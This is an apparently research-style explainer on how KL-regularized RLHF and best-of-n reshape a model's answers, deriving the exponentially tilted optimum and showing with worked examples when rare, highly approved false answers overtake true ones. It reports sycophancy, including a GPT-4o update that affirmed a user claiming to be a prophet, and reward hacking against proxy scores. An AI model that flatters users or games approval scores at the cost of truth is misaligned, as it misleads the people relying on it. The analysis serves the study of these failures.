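# Which answers a KL-regularized policy favors: true and false answers under exponential tilting

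## What happens to true answers when a model is optimized for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using people's judgments of its answers. A developer shows raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, records which one they prefer, fits a numerical score to those preferences, and then changes the model so that its answers score higher. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF within a longer process called post-training. Another part of post-training rewards a model for answers that a program can verify, such as code that passes its tests. Approval matters most for questions whose answers no program can verify, which make up a large share of what people ask.

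The score in RLHF represents approval, and an answer can win approval without being true. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. In an example that Lambert reprints, it warmly affirmed a user who claimed to be "god" and a "prophet". Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behavior when it gives support and confidence more weight than accuracy.

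Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are sometimes true and sometimes false, and a developer optimizes the model for approval while keeping it close to the original model. Do true answers become more or less common?

### The base policy

A language model samples its answers, so a prompt such as "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" yields different wordings on different tries and sometimes a different claim. The *base policy* is the model's distribution over answers to that prompt before anyone optimizes the model for approval. It gives each possible answer y a probability π₀(y). In RLHF, the starting point is most often a model that has already learned to follow instructions, not a "base model" in the usual sense of one fresh from pretraining on raw text. Lambert notes that the starting point can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

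Each answer counts as either true or false, and p is the probability that an answer drawn from the base policy is true. This requires a rule for classifying answers that are not clearly either, such as a refusal, a hedge, or a long reply with nine correct statements and one wrong one. The mathematics works for any rule that classifies every answer as true or false, but its conclusions are about truth as that rule defines it.

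### From pairwise judgments to a score

Developers usually turn raters' judgments into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a number r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). They fit a *reward model*, commonly a language model with an extra layer that outputs r, so that these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

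The resulting number is the *approval score*. Raters split evenly between two answers with equal scores. They prefer an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time, and one with a three-point lead about 95% of the time. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, because adding the same constant to all of them changes none of the predicted preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a constant also leaves the optimized policy unchanged.

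Whether an answer is true affects its score only through the raters' judgments. A rater who knows the subject may prefer the correct answer because it is correct, while one who does not has to go by tone, detail and fit with existing beliefs. How strongly real raters and reward models favor truth has to be measured, because it does not follow from the definition of the score.

Much of the literature describes the same gap using two rewards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *proxy reward*, which a developer can compute and optimize, from the *true reward*, which is the real quality of the answer. "True" here describes the reward rather than the answer, so a false answer has a true reward too. If only truth mattered, the true reward would be 1 for every true answer and 0 for every false one, whatever the raters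 thought.

### KL divergence and the penalty on it

A developer who maximized the score and nothing else would push the model toward a single top-scoring answer. To prevent this, RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the standard measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For an optimized policy π it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

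The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the base policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the optimized policy keeps only half of the base policy's probability and rescales that half to sum to one, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it keeps only 1%, the divergence is about 4.6 nats. Giving any probability to an answer that the base policy can never produce makes the divergence infinite, so a policy under this penalty can only redistribute probability among answers that were already possible.

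Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, so its scores mean little when the policy produces very different ones. Second, the penalty keeps answers varied, because training without it would collapse the policy onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert's examples of training gone wrong include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that reaches an extremely wrong result. According to Lambert's textbook, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

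Put together, the training objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

(average score under π) − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀).

The number β is the *tilt strength*. A large β weakens the penalty relative to the score, so the policy can shift further toward high-scoring answers. The *KL budget* is the divergence from the base policy that an optimized policy is allowed, or turns out to have. The objective's exact solution is the base policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(βr) and the results rescaled to sum to one. Actual training only approximates this solution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the same solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and point out that the usual algorithms are designed to come near it when they run almost to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

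### Best-of-n

*Best-of-n* sampling optimizes for approval without any training. It draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning for writing summaries, one that amounts to a mildly optimized policy. Lambert reports that companies now often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where the system does extra computation for a single query.

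With n = 1, best-of-n returns the base policy unchanged. Raising n favors high-scoring answers more strongly, much as raising β does in training. Best-of-n selects an answer based only on the order of the scores, not their size.

Khalaf and colleagues use the *winner's curse* in auctions to illustrate a known hazard of selecting the highest estimate. When many bidders estimate an item's worth, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Likewise, the top-scoring answer out of many tends to be one whose score is too high.

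### The case that makes the question hard

If raters reliably gave every true answer a higher score than every false one, the question would answer itself. The hard case is one where true answers earn slightly more approval on average, while a few false answers earn a great deal. For the Great Wall prompt, imagine a base policy with these answers:

| Answer | Share of base policy | Approval score |
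|---|---|---|
| True: a plain "no", with the reason | 50% | 1.0 |
| False: a flat "yes" | 47.5% | 0.7 |
| False: a vivid "yes", with an astronaut's invented testimony | 2.5% | 4.0 |

The numbers are invented but ordinary. Among answers sampled from the base policy, the true ones average 1.0 and the false ones average 0.865. The difference between these means is the *average edge* δ, which here is 0.135 in favor of truth.

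Intuitively, this edge should compound. Optimization favors answers that score higher, and true answers score higher on average, so they should become more common and eventually dominant as optimization increases. A small δ would only slow the process.

A proof by Shapira and colleagues supports the reply when optimization is gentle. They showed that when β is small enough, the kind of answer with the higher mean score becomes more likely. They study only whether a model agrees with a false belief that the user has signaled, but the mathematics applies to any division of answers into two groups. The proof does not establish that the same result holds when β is large.

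Best-of-n on the Great Wall prompt shows why that step needs checking. The average edge is 0.135 in favor of truth throughout, but it compounds only for small n. The method returns a true answer whenever the sample contains at least one true answer and no vivid false one. This happens 50% of the time at n = 1, 72.5% at n = 2, and 85% at n = 4. But each further draw is another chance to include the vivid false answer, which scores higher than every other answer. The share of true answers falls to 67% at n = 16, 44% at n = 32, and 8% at n = 100.

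The example was chosen to make the reversal easy to see, but the effect does not depend on a single extreme answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two bell curves. If the incorrect answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, the accuracy of best-of-n rises at first and then falls toward zero as n grows. Shapira and colleagues warn that for the exponentially reweighted policy, too, a few rare answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction predicted from the averages.

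None of this shows that reversal is the usual outcome. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in real pools of answers scored by real reward models and found few, all in code generation. The intuitive reply may well be right for many prompts, but the average edge alone is not enough to show that it is.

### One answer's score and the distribution of scores

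δ is the difference between the average scores of true and false answers, and very different sets of scores can have the same averages. The reply mistakenly treats δ as a bonus added to each true answer's score. If the true answers' scores were the false answers' scores with δ added to each, more optimization would keep favoring true answers, but a difference in averages doesn't guarantee this.

A reward model always gives the same score to the same prompt and answer. The distribution of scores, which comes from drawing many answers from the base policy and scoring each one, depends on both the policy and the reward model. If a developer replaces the base policy with one that invents astronaut testimony twice as often, no answer's score changes, but the false answers' average rises to about 1.03 and the true answers' average edge over them becomes slightly negative.

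Whether true or false answers gain depends on the distribution of scores within each group, and under strong optimization the *upper tails* of these distributions matter most. An upper tail consists of the highest-scoring answers the base policy can produce, which are often very rare. Gui and colleagues report that in best-of-n with n = 64, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1% of the base policy's scores. Common measures of a reward model's quality, such as the share of pairs it ranks correctly, average over the whole range of answers, so errors confined to that top 1% barely change them.

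### Notation

All of the following quantities belong to a single prompt. The average edge can favor truth on one prompt and falsehood on the next.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π₀(y) | Probability of answer y under the base policy |
| r(y) | Approval score of answer y |
| p | Probability that an answer drawn from the base policy is true |
| δ | Average edge: mean score of true answers minus mean score of false answers, under the base policy |
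| β | Tilt strength: the multiplier on the score in exp(βr) |
| n | Number of answers drawn in best-of-n |
| U(y) | Base quantile: the fraction of base-policy answers that score no higher than y |

Papers use β for two quantities that are inverses of each other. Shapira and colleagues use it for the tilt strength, as above, so a larger β means a policy further from the base. Rafailov and colleagues use it for the coefficient on the KL penalty, so their exponent is r/β and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the base. Lambert follows the second convention when deriving the optimal policy. The symbol λ is ambiguous in the same way, since Khalaf and colleagues use it for the tilt strength while Lambert elsewhere uses λ_KL for the penalty coefficient. The β_n in the paper by Yano and colleagues is unrelated to either quantity and is a rescaled gap between the highest scores expected from correct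 and from incorrect answers.

A penalty coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to a tilt strength of 10, so a reader who mistakes the coefficient for the tilt strength underestimates the pressure on the model by a factor of 100.

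## The optimal policy as the base distribution reweighted by exponentiated approval

For a single prompt, the training objective gives every possible policy π a value

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀).

We can prove that the exponentially reweighted base policy is optimal by rewriting J, without comparing policies one by one, which would be infeasible because a prompt has so many possible answers. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove the result in much the form below in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. The result is older than RLHF for language models, and Shapira and colleagues credit it to papers from 2006 and 2010.

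### Deriving the optimum

Start by writing out the KL divergence as a sum and moving 1/β to the front:

J(π) = (1/β) Σ_y π(y) [βr(y) − log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Because βr(y) is the logarithm of exp(βr(y)), the bracket collapses into one logarithm:

J(π) = (1/β) Σ_y π(y) log(π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) / π(y)).

This is almost a negative KL divergence between π and the reweighted base policy. The obstacle is that the numbers π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) do not sum to one. Their sum is the *normalizer*

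Z = Σ_y π₀(y) exp(βr(y)),

which is also the average of exp(βr) over answers drawn from the base policy. Dividing by Z produces a proper distribution, the tilted policy:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z.

Now replace π₀(y) exp(βr(y)) with Z · π_β(y). The probabilities in π sum to one, so log Z comes out of the sum, leaving

J(π) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second penalizes differences from π_β. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. (This follows from log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1.) The tilted policy π_β is therefore the unique maximizer, and its value is (1/β) log Z. Any other policy falls short of that value by exactly (1/β) KL(π‖π_β).

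The proof requires Z to be finite, a condition that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states. Z is finite when answers have a maximum length, because a finite vocabulary then allows only finitely many answers. Without a maximum, Z could diverge if longer answers gained score faster than they lost probability.

### What the formula implies

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z:

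π_β(a)/π_β(b) = (π₀(a)/π₀(b)) · exp(β(r(a) − r(b))).

The optimized policy's odds of answer a over answer b are the base odds times exp(β(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the score, and they don't depend on any other answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that a rater prefers a to b, so the tilt multiplies the base odds by these preference odds raised to the power β. If 73% of raters prefer a, the tilt multiplies the base odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 10, so a modest majority among raters can become near-certainty in the optimized policy.

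Whether an answer gains probability overall, however, depends on the other answers. Its probability grows when exp(βr(y)) is greater than Z, or equivalently when its score is above (1/β) log Z. When β is close to zero, this break-even score is close to the base policy's mean score. It rises with β and approaches the highest score of any answer the base policy can produce. An answer with an above-average score can therefore gain under a weak tilt and lose under a stronger one. The formula does not distinguish true answers from false ones unless we split Z into their separate contributions.

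No tilt can raise a base probability of exactly zero, but such zeros are rare in practice. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that a language model's output layer normally gives every token a positive probability, so every finite answer that the generation rules permit has one too. A strong tilt can overcome a very small base probability. If one answer has a base probability of 50% and another has a base probability of one in a billion, the rare answer needs a lead of 20 points to become equally likely at β = 1. At β = 10 it needs a lead of 2 points, which corresponds to about 88% of raters preferring it.

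Adding a constant c to every score leaves the policy unchanged, because exp(βr(y)) and Z are both multiplied by exp(βc), which cancels. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores. Two reward models can rank all answers identically and still produce very different tilted policies at the same β if one spreads its scores more widely.

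### The KL divergence of the tilted policy

For the tilted policy, the logarithm of π_β(y)/π₀(y) is βr(y) − log Z. Averaging it over answers drawn from π_β gives the KL divergence that the policy spends:

KL(π_β‖π₀) = β · (mean score under π_β) − log Z.

The KL divergence of π_β from the base policy never falls as β increases. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is the mean score under π_β, and the derivative of that mean is the variance of the scores under π_β. The derivative of the divergence is therefore β times the variance, which is positive unless all the available answers have the same score. As β grows without limit, the policy approaches the base policy restricted to its top-scoring answers, and the divergence approaches its upper limit, the negative logarithm of those answers' combined base probability.

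No policy with the same or smaller KL divergence from the base distribution has a higher mean score than the tilted policy. Such a policy would have a higher J, but the derivation shows that the tilted policy maximizes J. A developer can therefore set either β or a KL budget and get the same family of policies.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a base policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their approval scores are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, exponentiating the scores gives 1, 2.718 and 20.086. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 0.600, 0.815 and 2.009, which sum to Z = 3.424. Dividing each by Z gives the tilted probabilities, about 0.175, 0.238 and 0.587.

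The mean score rises from 0.6 to about 2.00. Since log Z is about 1.23, the KL divergence is 2.00 − 1.23, or about 0.77 nats. The same calculation at other tilt strengths gives:

| β | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 3) | Mean score | Break-even score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0.60 (limit) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.389 | 0.321 | 0.290 | 1.19 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
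| 1 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 2.00 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.935 | 2.86 | 1.88 | 1.95 |

Answer B scores above the base average, and its share rises at first, from 0.300 to 0.321. By β = 1 the break-even score has risen above 1, and B's share has fallen below 0.300. B's odds relative to A improve throughout, but its share falls because C, which started with only a tenth of the probability, ends up with most of it.

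In this example, the optimal policy at β = 1 does not return C every time. A policy that did would have a mean score of 3 but a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats, so its J would be about 0.70, compared with 1.23 for the tilted policy and 0.60 for the base policy.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, exp(βr) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and the tilted policy is the posterior. In the three-answer example, the prior is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the evidence favors the answers in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 20, and Z is the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. On this view, the KL penalty is part of what makes the problem one of inference, and training searches for the network closest to the posterior.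 A reasoner would make this update on learning that an answer had won approval, not on learning that it was true. Korbak and colleagues also use this reading to distinguish two failures. A developer can choose the wrong target distribution, for instance by exponentiating a bad score, or choose a good target and fail to reach it.

### From the optimum to a trained model

The derivation treats each prompt separately and lets the policy be any distribution. Dandapanthula and colleagues call the step from this result to actual post-training a "simplifying assumption". A real model is one network that uses the same parameters for every prompt, and training maximizes J averaged over prompts. Korbak and colleagues note that such a network may be unable to represent the posterior. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that J then falls short of its unrestricted maximum by (1/β)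 KL(π‖π_β), averaged over prompts. A network that cannot match every tilted policy can do best by staying close to most of them while remaining far from a few. The KL divergence of a whole training run is also an average over prompts, and at a fixed β, a prompt whose answers differ widely in score contributes more to it than one whose answers all score about the same.

Even for one prompt, a developer cannot simply compute the tilted policy, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues observe that even estimating it is expensive. Their own method, direct preference optimization, avoids the problem by solving the formula for the score:

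r(y) = (1/β) log(π_β(y)/π₀(y)) + (1/β) log Z.

The term with Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. A developer can then fit the policy to the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classical method for RLHF, repeatedly samples answers from the model, subtracts a KL penalty from each answer's score, and makes a limited update so that the better answers become more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as "one approximate optimizer" of the objective, with several parts that all have to work, including sampling and variance control.

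It is unclear how far PPO falls short of the optimal policy in practice. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) call PPO's motivation heuristic and its treatment of the KL constraint ad hoc in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, but their alternative only matched PPO at optimizing the RLHF objective. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), standard PPO reached a mean reward of 9.07 on a helpfulness task, while two variants with a second KL penalty reached 9.52 and 9.58. A policy with higher reward isn't necessarily closer to the optimum, since it may also diverge more from the base distribution, but the paper also reports that the variants improved the trade-off frontier.

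Some training setups depart from the formula more fundamentally because the code does not implement the penalty in the objective. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers, then either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss that the optimizer minimizes. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two common estimators in both positions. When the model trains on its own fresh samples, only subtracting the plain log-ratio estimator from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. If the same estimator is added to the loss instead, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty exerts no systematic pull toward the base policy, whatever the value of β. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that this second configuration could make training unstable. The unbiased configuration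 produced better models, both on mathematics and on subjects outside the training task. The rewards came from checking answers, so the experiments show how the penalty behaves but provide little evidence about approval scores.

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, has a different optimum. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the algorithm's stationary policies and shows that they are not exponential tilts. With groups of two, only the order of the two rewards matters. With very large groups, the algorithm in effect divides the reward by its standard deviation under the current policy, so how strongly it favors higher-reward answers depends on how much that policy's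 rewards vary.

GRPO's penalty also behaves like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, KL(π₀‖π). This swap changes the optimal policy even without the rescaling. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimal policy under a swapped penalty as each base probability divided by β(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three answers above at β = 1, these probabilities are about 0.19, 0.14 and 0.67, compared with 0.175, 0.238 and 0.587 under the tilt. Vojnovic and Yun show that restoring the usual KL divergence and dropping the division by the standard deviation recovers the RLHF solution.

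Where a method does aim at the tilt, a developer can compare two trained models without knowing Z. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares models by their mean score minus (1/β) times their KL divergence from the base model. The model with the higher value is closer to the tilted policy, as measured by KL(π‖π_β). The developer would need log Z to calculate how far the better model still is from the tilted policy.

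Indirect evidence is weaker. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that mean reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. This follows from the tilt when β is small, because the mean score rises by about β times the variance of the base scores and the divergence by about β²/2 times that variance. But almost any smooth path that raises the score begins the same way, so the pattern does not distinguish the tilt from other paths. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit KL penalty often differs little in practice from stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold.

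Sampling creates a gap between the trained policy and the optimal one, which matters especially for the upper tail of scores. The formula reweights every answer, including those the model has never been seen to produce, whereas PPO and GRPO learn only from answers that the model samples. *The Invisible Leash* describes many correct answers as so rare that they are effectively invisible under finite sampling, and the same holds for rare false ones. A million draws from the base policy have about a 0.1% chance of including an answer with a probability of one in a billion. If that answer is false and has an extremely high score, it could dominate the tilted policy at a large β but never influence training, unless the model first learned to favor similar answers that it did sample.

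## Why moment generating functions, not averages, rank true against false answers

The normalizer Z sums contributions from every answer to a prompt. Splitting this sum into one part for true answers and one for false answers gives an exact rule for which kind gains probability. Average scores determine which kind gains only when β is close to zero.

### Splitting the normalizer by truth

M_T(β) is the average of exp(βr) over the true answers that the base policy produces, and M_F(β) is the same average over the false answers. Each is a *moment generating function*, so called because its derivatives at β = 0 are the mean score, the mean squared score, the mean cubed score and so on. It therefore depends on the whole distribution of scores within a class of answers, not only on their mean.

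A fraction p of the base policy's answers are true, so

Z = p · M_T(β) + (1 − p) · M_F(β).

The tilted policy gives a true answer with probability p · M_T(β)/Z and a false one with probability (1 − p) · M_F(β)/Z. Dividing the two cancels Z:

odds of a true answer after tilting = p/(1 − p) × M_T(β)/M_F(β).

The logarithm of the second factor is the *log-odds shift*, L(β) = log M_T(β) − log M_F(β). Tilting raises the odds of a true answer when L(β) is positive and lowers them when it is negative. The base rate p does not appear in L(β), so if the score distributions within the two classes are fixed, tilting multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the base policy is right 5% or 95% of the time.

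Shapira and colleagues state the result as a change in probability. Their Theorem 1 covers any bounded property g of an answer. Tilting changes the average of g by Cov(g, exp(βr))/Z, where the covariance is under the base policy. Their Corollary 2 specializes this to properties that an answer either has or lacks. With g = 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones, it becomes

change in the share of true answers = p(1 − p)(M_T(β) − M_F(β))/Z.

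In their paper, g = 1 marks agreement with a false belief that the user has signaled, so a positive change means more sycophancy. The theorem holds for any g, so we can apply it directly to truth by letting g = 1 mark a true answer. We can also use a graded g, such as 0.9 for a reply with nine correct statements and one wrong one. This is safer than swapping the paper's labels and reversing the sign, which works only if every answer either endorses the false belief or gives the truth. A model could tell a user who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon that it isn't, because most of it is underground. That answer disagrees with the user but is still false.

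Shapira and colleagues say that the shift is effectively eliminated when the base policy is confident, because the factor p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds only for moderate tilts. If 99% of base answers are true and M_F is 110 times M_T, the odds of a true answer fall from 99 to 0.9, and its probability falls to 47%.

### Why averages decide only under a weak tilt

At β = 0, both moment generating functions equal 1 and L is zero. Just as the derivative of log Z is the tilted policy's mean score, the derivative of log M for one class is that class's mean score under the tilted policy. Subtracting one class from the other gives the slope of L:

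L′(β) = (mean score of true answers under π_β) − (mean score of false answers under π_β).

At β = 0 this slope is the average edge δ, so L(β) is about βδ for small β. The class with the higher mean therefore gains first, as Shapira and colleagues show in their Theorem 2. But as β grows, each class's tilted mean moves toward its highest scores. The slope at β = 5 depends on the means after tilting at β = 5, which δ does not determine. The tilted mean moves faster in a class with more varied scores, much as the wider bell curve eventually comes out ahead under best-of-n in the model by Yano and colleagues.

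Theorem 2 guarantees that some range of small β exists but does not give its width. On the Great Wall prompt, where the average edge favors truth, the true share under tilting never reaches 51%, returns to 50% at about β = 0.36, and falls to 37% at β = 1.

The average edge can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose all false answers score 0, while 90% of true answers score 1 and the other 10% are garbled and score −10. The true answers' mean is −0.1, so δ favors false answers. But as β grows, exp(−10β) quickly becomes negligible, so the garbled answers add almost nothing to M_T. The tilted policy favors false answers only when β is below about 0.02. At β = 1, with equal base shares, true answers make up 71% of its answers.

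The rate at which true answers beat false ones can't replace a comparison of moment generating functions either. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters prefer one class to the other in nearly all comparisons, yet the preferred class has the lower mean score because its rare losses imply enormous score differences. In the example below, true answers win 90% of comparisons and the ranking still reverses.

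### A two-point example

Let half of the base policy's answers be true, and let every true answer score 0.60. Among the false answers, 90% score 0.45 and 10% score 0.95, for a mean of 0.50. The average edge is 0.10 in favor of truth. The two moment generating functions are

M_T(β) = exp(0.60β) and M_F(β) = 0.9 exp(0.45β) + 0.1 exp(0.95β).

At β = 1, M_T is 1.822 and M_F is 1.670. Their ratio is 1.091, so the odds of a true answer rise from 1 to 1.091 and its share rises to 52%. Other tilt strengths give:

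| β | L(β) | Tilted mean score, true | Tilted mean score, false | Share of true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 10 | −1.26 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 22% |

The true share peaks at β = 2.7, where the tilted mean of the false answers reaches 0.60. By then the 0.95 answers make up 30% of the false ones, up from 10% in the base policy. Between β = 2.7 and β = 5, true answers are still more common than in the base policy, but each increase in β makes them less common. A developer who compared only the base model with a model trained at β = 4 would see that truthfulness had improved and might expect a stronger tilt to improve it further.

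Past β = 5 the share of true answers drops below its starting point, and it approaches zero as β grows, even though nine out of ten false answers score below every true answer. An appendix example from Shapira and colleagues has the same form, with one class that always scores 1 and another that usually scores 0 but occasionally scores much higher. In their example, the rare high scores belong to answers that do not endorse the user's false belief, so the reversal reduces sycophancy.

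### The effective score of a class

For a given β, we can replace all the scores in a class with a single number that leaves the class's total weight unchanged. That number is the *effective score*,

K(β) = (1/β) log M(β).

If every true answer scored K_T(β) and every false answer scored K_F(β), tilting at that β would produce the same share of true answers as the real scores do. Since L(β) = β(K_T(β) − K_F(β)), the class with the higher effective score gains. (The same difference gives the size of the penalty with which Shapira and colleagues propose to correct a reward.)

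The effective score is close to the class's mean score when β is near zero and approaches the class's maximum score as β grows. In the two-point example, K_T is 0.60 at every β because the true answers all have the same score. For the false answers, K_F is 0.51 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 2.7, 0.60 at β = 5 and 0.73 at β = 10, and it approaches 0.95 as β increases further.

K(β) never falls as β increases, because its derivative is a KL divergence divided by β², which cannot be negative. This is the divergence of the tilted class from the original class, and it equals β times the tilted mean minus log M(β). It is zero only when every answer in the class has the same score. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) uses the same quantity to combine a model's errors on many training examples into one number, and proves that it rises with the tilt under an assumption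 about the form of the error function. The KL argument does not need that assumption, and *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) states the result without it.

Economists call the effective score a certainty equivalent, the sure payment a person would accept in place of a gamble. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, identify it with the certainty equivalent of someone whose attitude to risk does not change with wealth. A positive β corresponds to a taste for risk, and a larger β to a stronger one. At β = 10, such a person would turn down a sure 0.60 for a gamble paying 0.45 with 90% probability and 0.95 with 10% probability, because the gamble is worth 0.73 to them. The tilted policy favors the class of false answers for the same reason.

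Li and colleagues also relate the effective score to the training objective. If a policy could give only true answers and were penalized for its KL divergence from the base policy's distribution over them, the highest value of mean score minus penalty it could reach would be K_T(β). The corresponding value for false answers is K_F(β). True answers therefore gain on false ones when K_T(β) is greater than K_F(β). Optimization can raise the mean score within a class only if the scores in that class vary.

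Effective scores also add up when the parts of a score are independent within each class. If those parts are a content score and a style score, each class's effective score is its effective content score plus its effective style score. If style has the same distribution among true and false answers, it then cancels from L(β) at every β, even if that distribution has a long upper tail. Style changes the share of true answers when its distribution differs between the classes or when it is related to content within a class. Raters' preference for confident wording therefore does not itself change that share if true and false answers are equally likely to have such wording and, within each class, it is unrelated to the rest of the score.

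### When true answers gain at every tilt strength

A developer rarely knows the exact β of a trained model, so it helps to know when true answers gain on false ones for every positive β. *First-order stochastic dominance* is a sufficient condition. It holds when, for every threshold s, the fraction of true answers scoring above s is at least as large as the fraction of false answers scoring above s, and is larger for some s. *Stochastic order characterization of uniform integrability and tightness* (2011) defines the same ordering through averages, where one variable is at least as large as another if every increasing, non-negative function has at least as high an average under it. For positive β, exp(βr) is such a function, so M_T(β) is at least M_F(β).

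Writing the difference between the moment generating functions in terms of thresholds makes the role of β visible:

M_T(β) − M_F(β) = β ∫ exp(βs) [P(r > s | true) − P(r > s | false)] ds.

Under dominance the bracket is never negative, so neither is the integral. In the two-point example the bracket is +0.9 for thresholds between 0.45 and 0.60, because all true answers but only a tenth of the false ones score above them. Between 0.60 and 0.95 it is −0.1. Without the exponential, the two areas are 0.135 and −0.035, which sum to the true answers' 0.10 lead in average score. The factor exp(βs) gives more weight to higher thresholds, and from about β = 5 the negative area outweighs the positive one.

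Dominance keeps the true share above its base value but does not make it rise steadily. Suppose half the false answers score 0 and half score 1, while half the true answers score 0.9 and half score 1. The true answers dominate. With equal base shares, the true share rises to about 62% near β = 3, then declines toward 50% without falling below it. It declines because only the answers scoring 1 matter under a strong tilt, and they make up half of each class.

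The true share never falls as β increases if higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be true as lower-scoring ones. Tilting changes how common each score is, but not the fraction of answers at that score that are true. Increasing β shifts probability toward higher scores, where this fraction is at least as high, so the overall true share cannot fall. The example just given doesn't meet this condition, because every answer scoring 0.9 is true but only half of those scoring 1 are.

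True answers can gain at every positive β only if their mean and maximum scores are both at least as high as those of false answers. The mean condition holds because L(β)/β approaches δ as β approaches zero, and the maximum condition holds because effective scores approach the maximum as β grows. These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If the two-point example also includes a kind of true answer that scores 1.0 and makes up one in a million true answers, then true answers have both the higher mean and the higher maximum, but they still lose ground between about β = 5 and β = 230. The tilt is strong enough for the one-in-a-million answer to outweigh the false answers at 0.95 only above that range.

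True answers can gain at every positive β without dominance. Suppose half the true answers score 0, half score 1, and every false answer scores 0.5. True answers still gain, even though the means are equal and half the true answers score below all the false ones. This case meets a weaker condition, the increasing convex order, under which every increasing convex function of the score has at least as high an average for true answers as for false ones. This condition is also sufficient, because exp(βr) is increasing and convex in r. Some true answers can score very low under it as long as enough others score high, which is useful when raters punish some truths severely.

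### Scores that are only 0 or 1

Averages do decide the matter at every β when a score can only be 0 or 1. If a fraction q of a class scores 1, then

M(β) = 1 + q(exp(β) − 1),

and q is also the class's mean. For any positive β, the class with the larger q has the larger M, so the average edge gives the correct direction under any tilt. Any other pair of values works as well, provided both classes use the same two values. The two-point example does not qualify, because its false answers have two possible scores and its true answers have a third.

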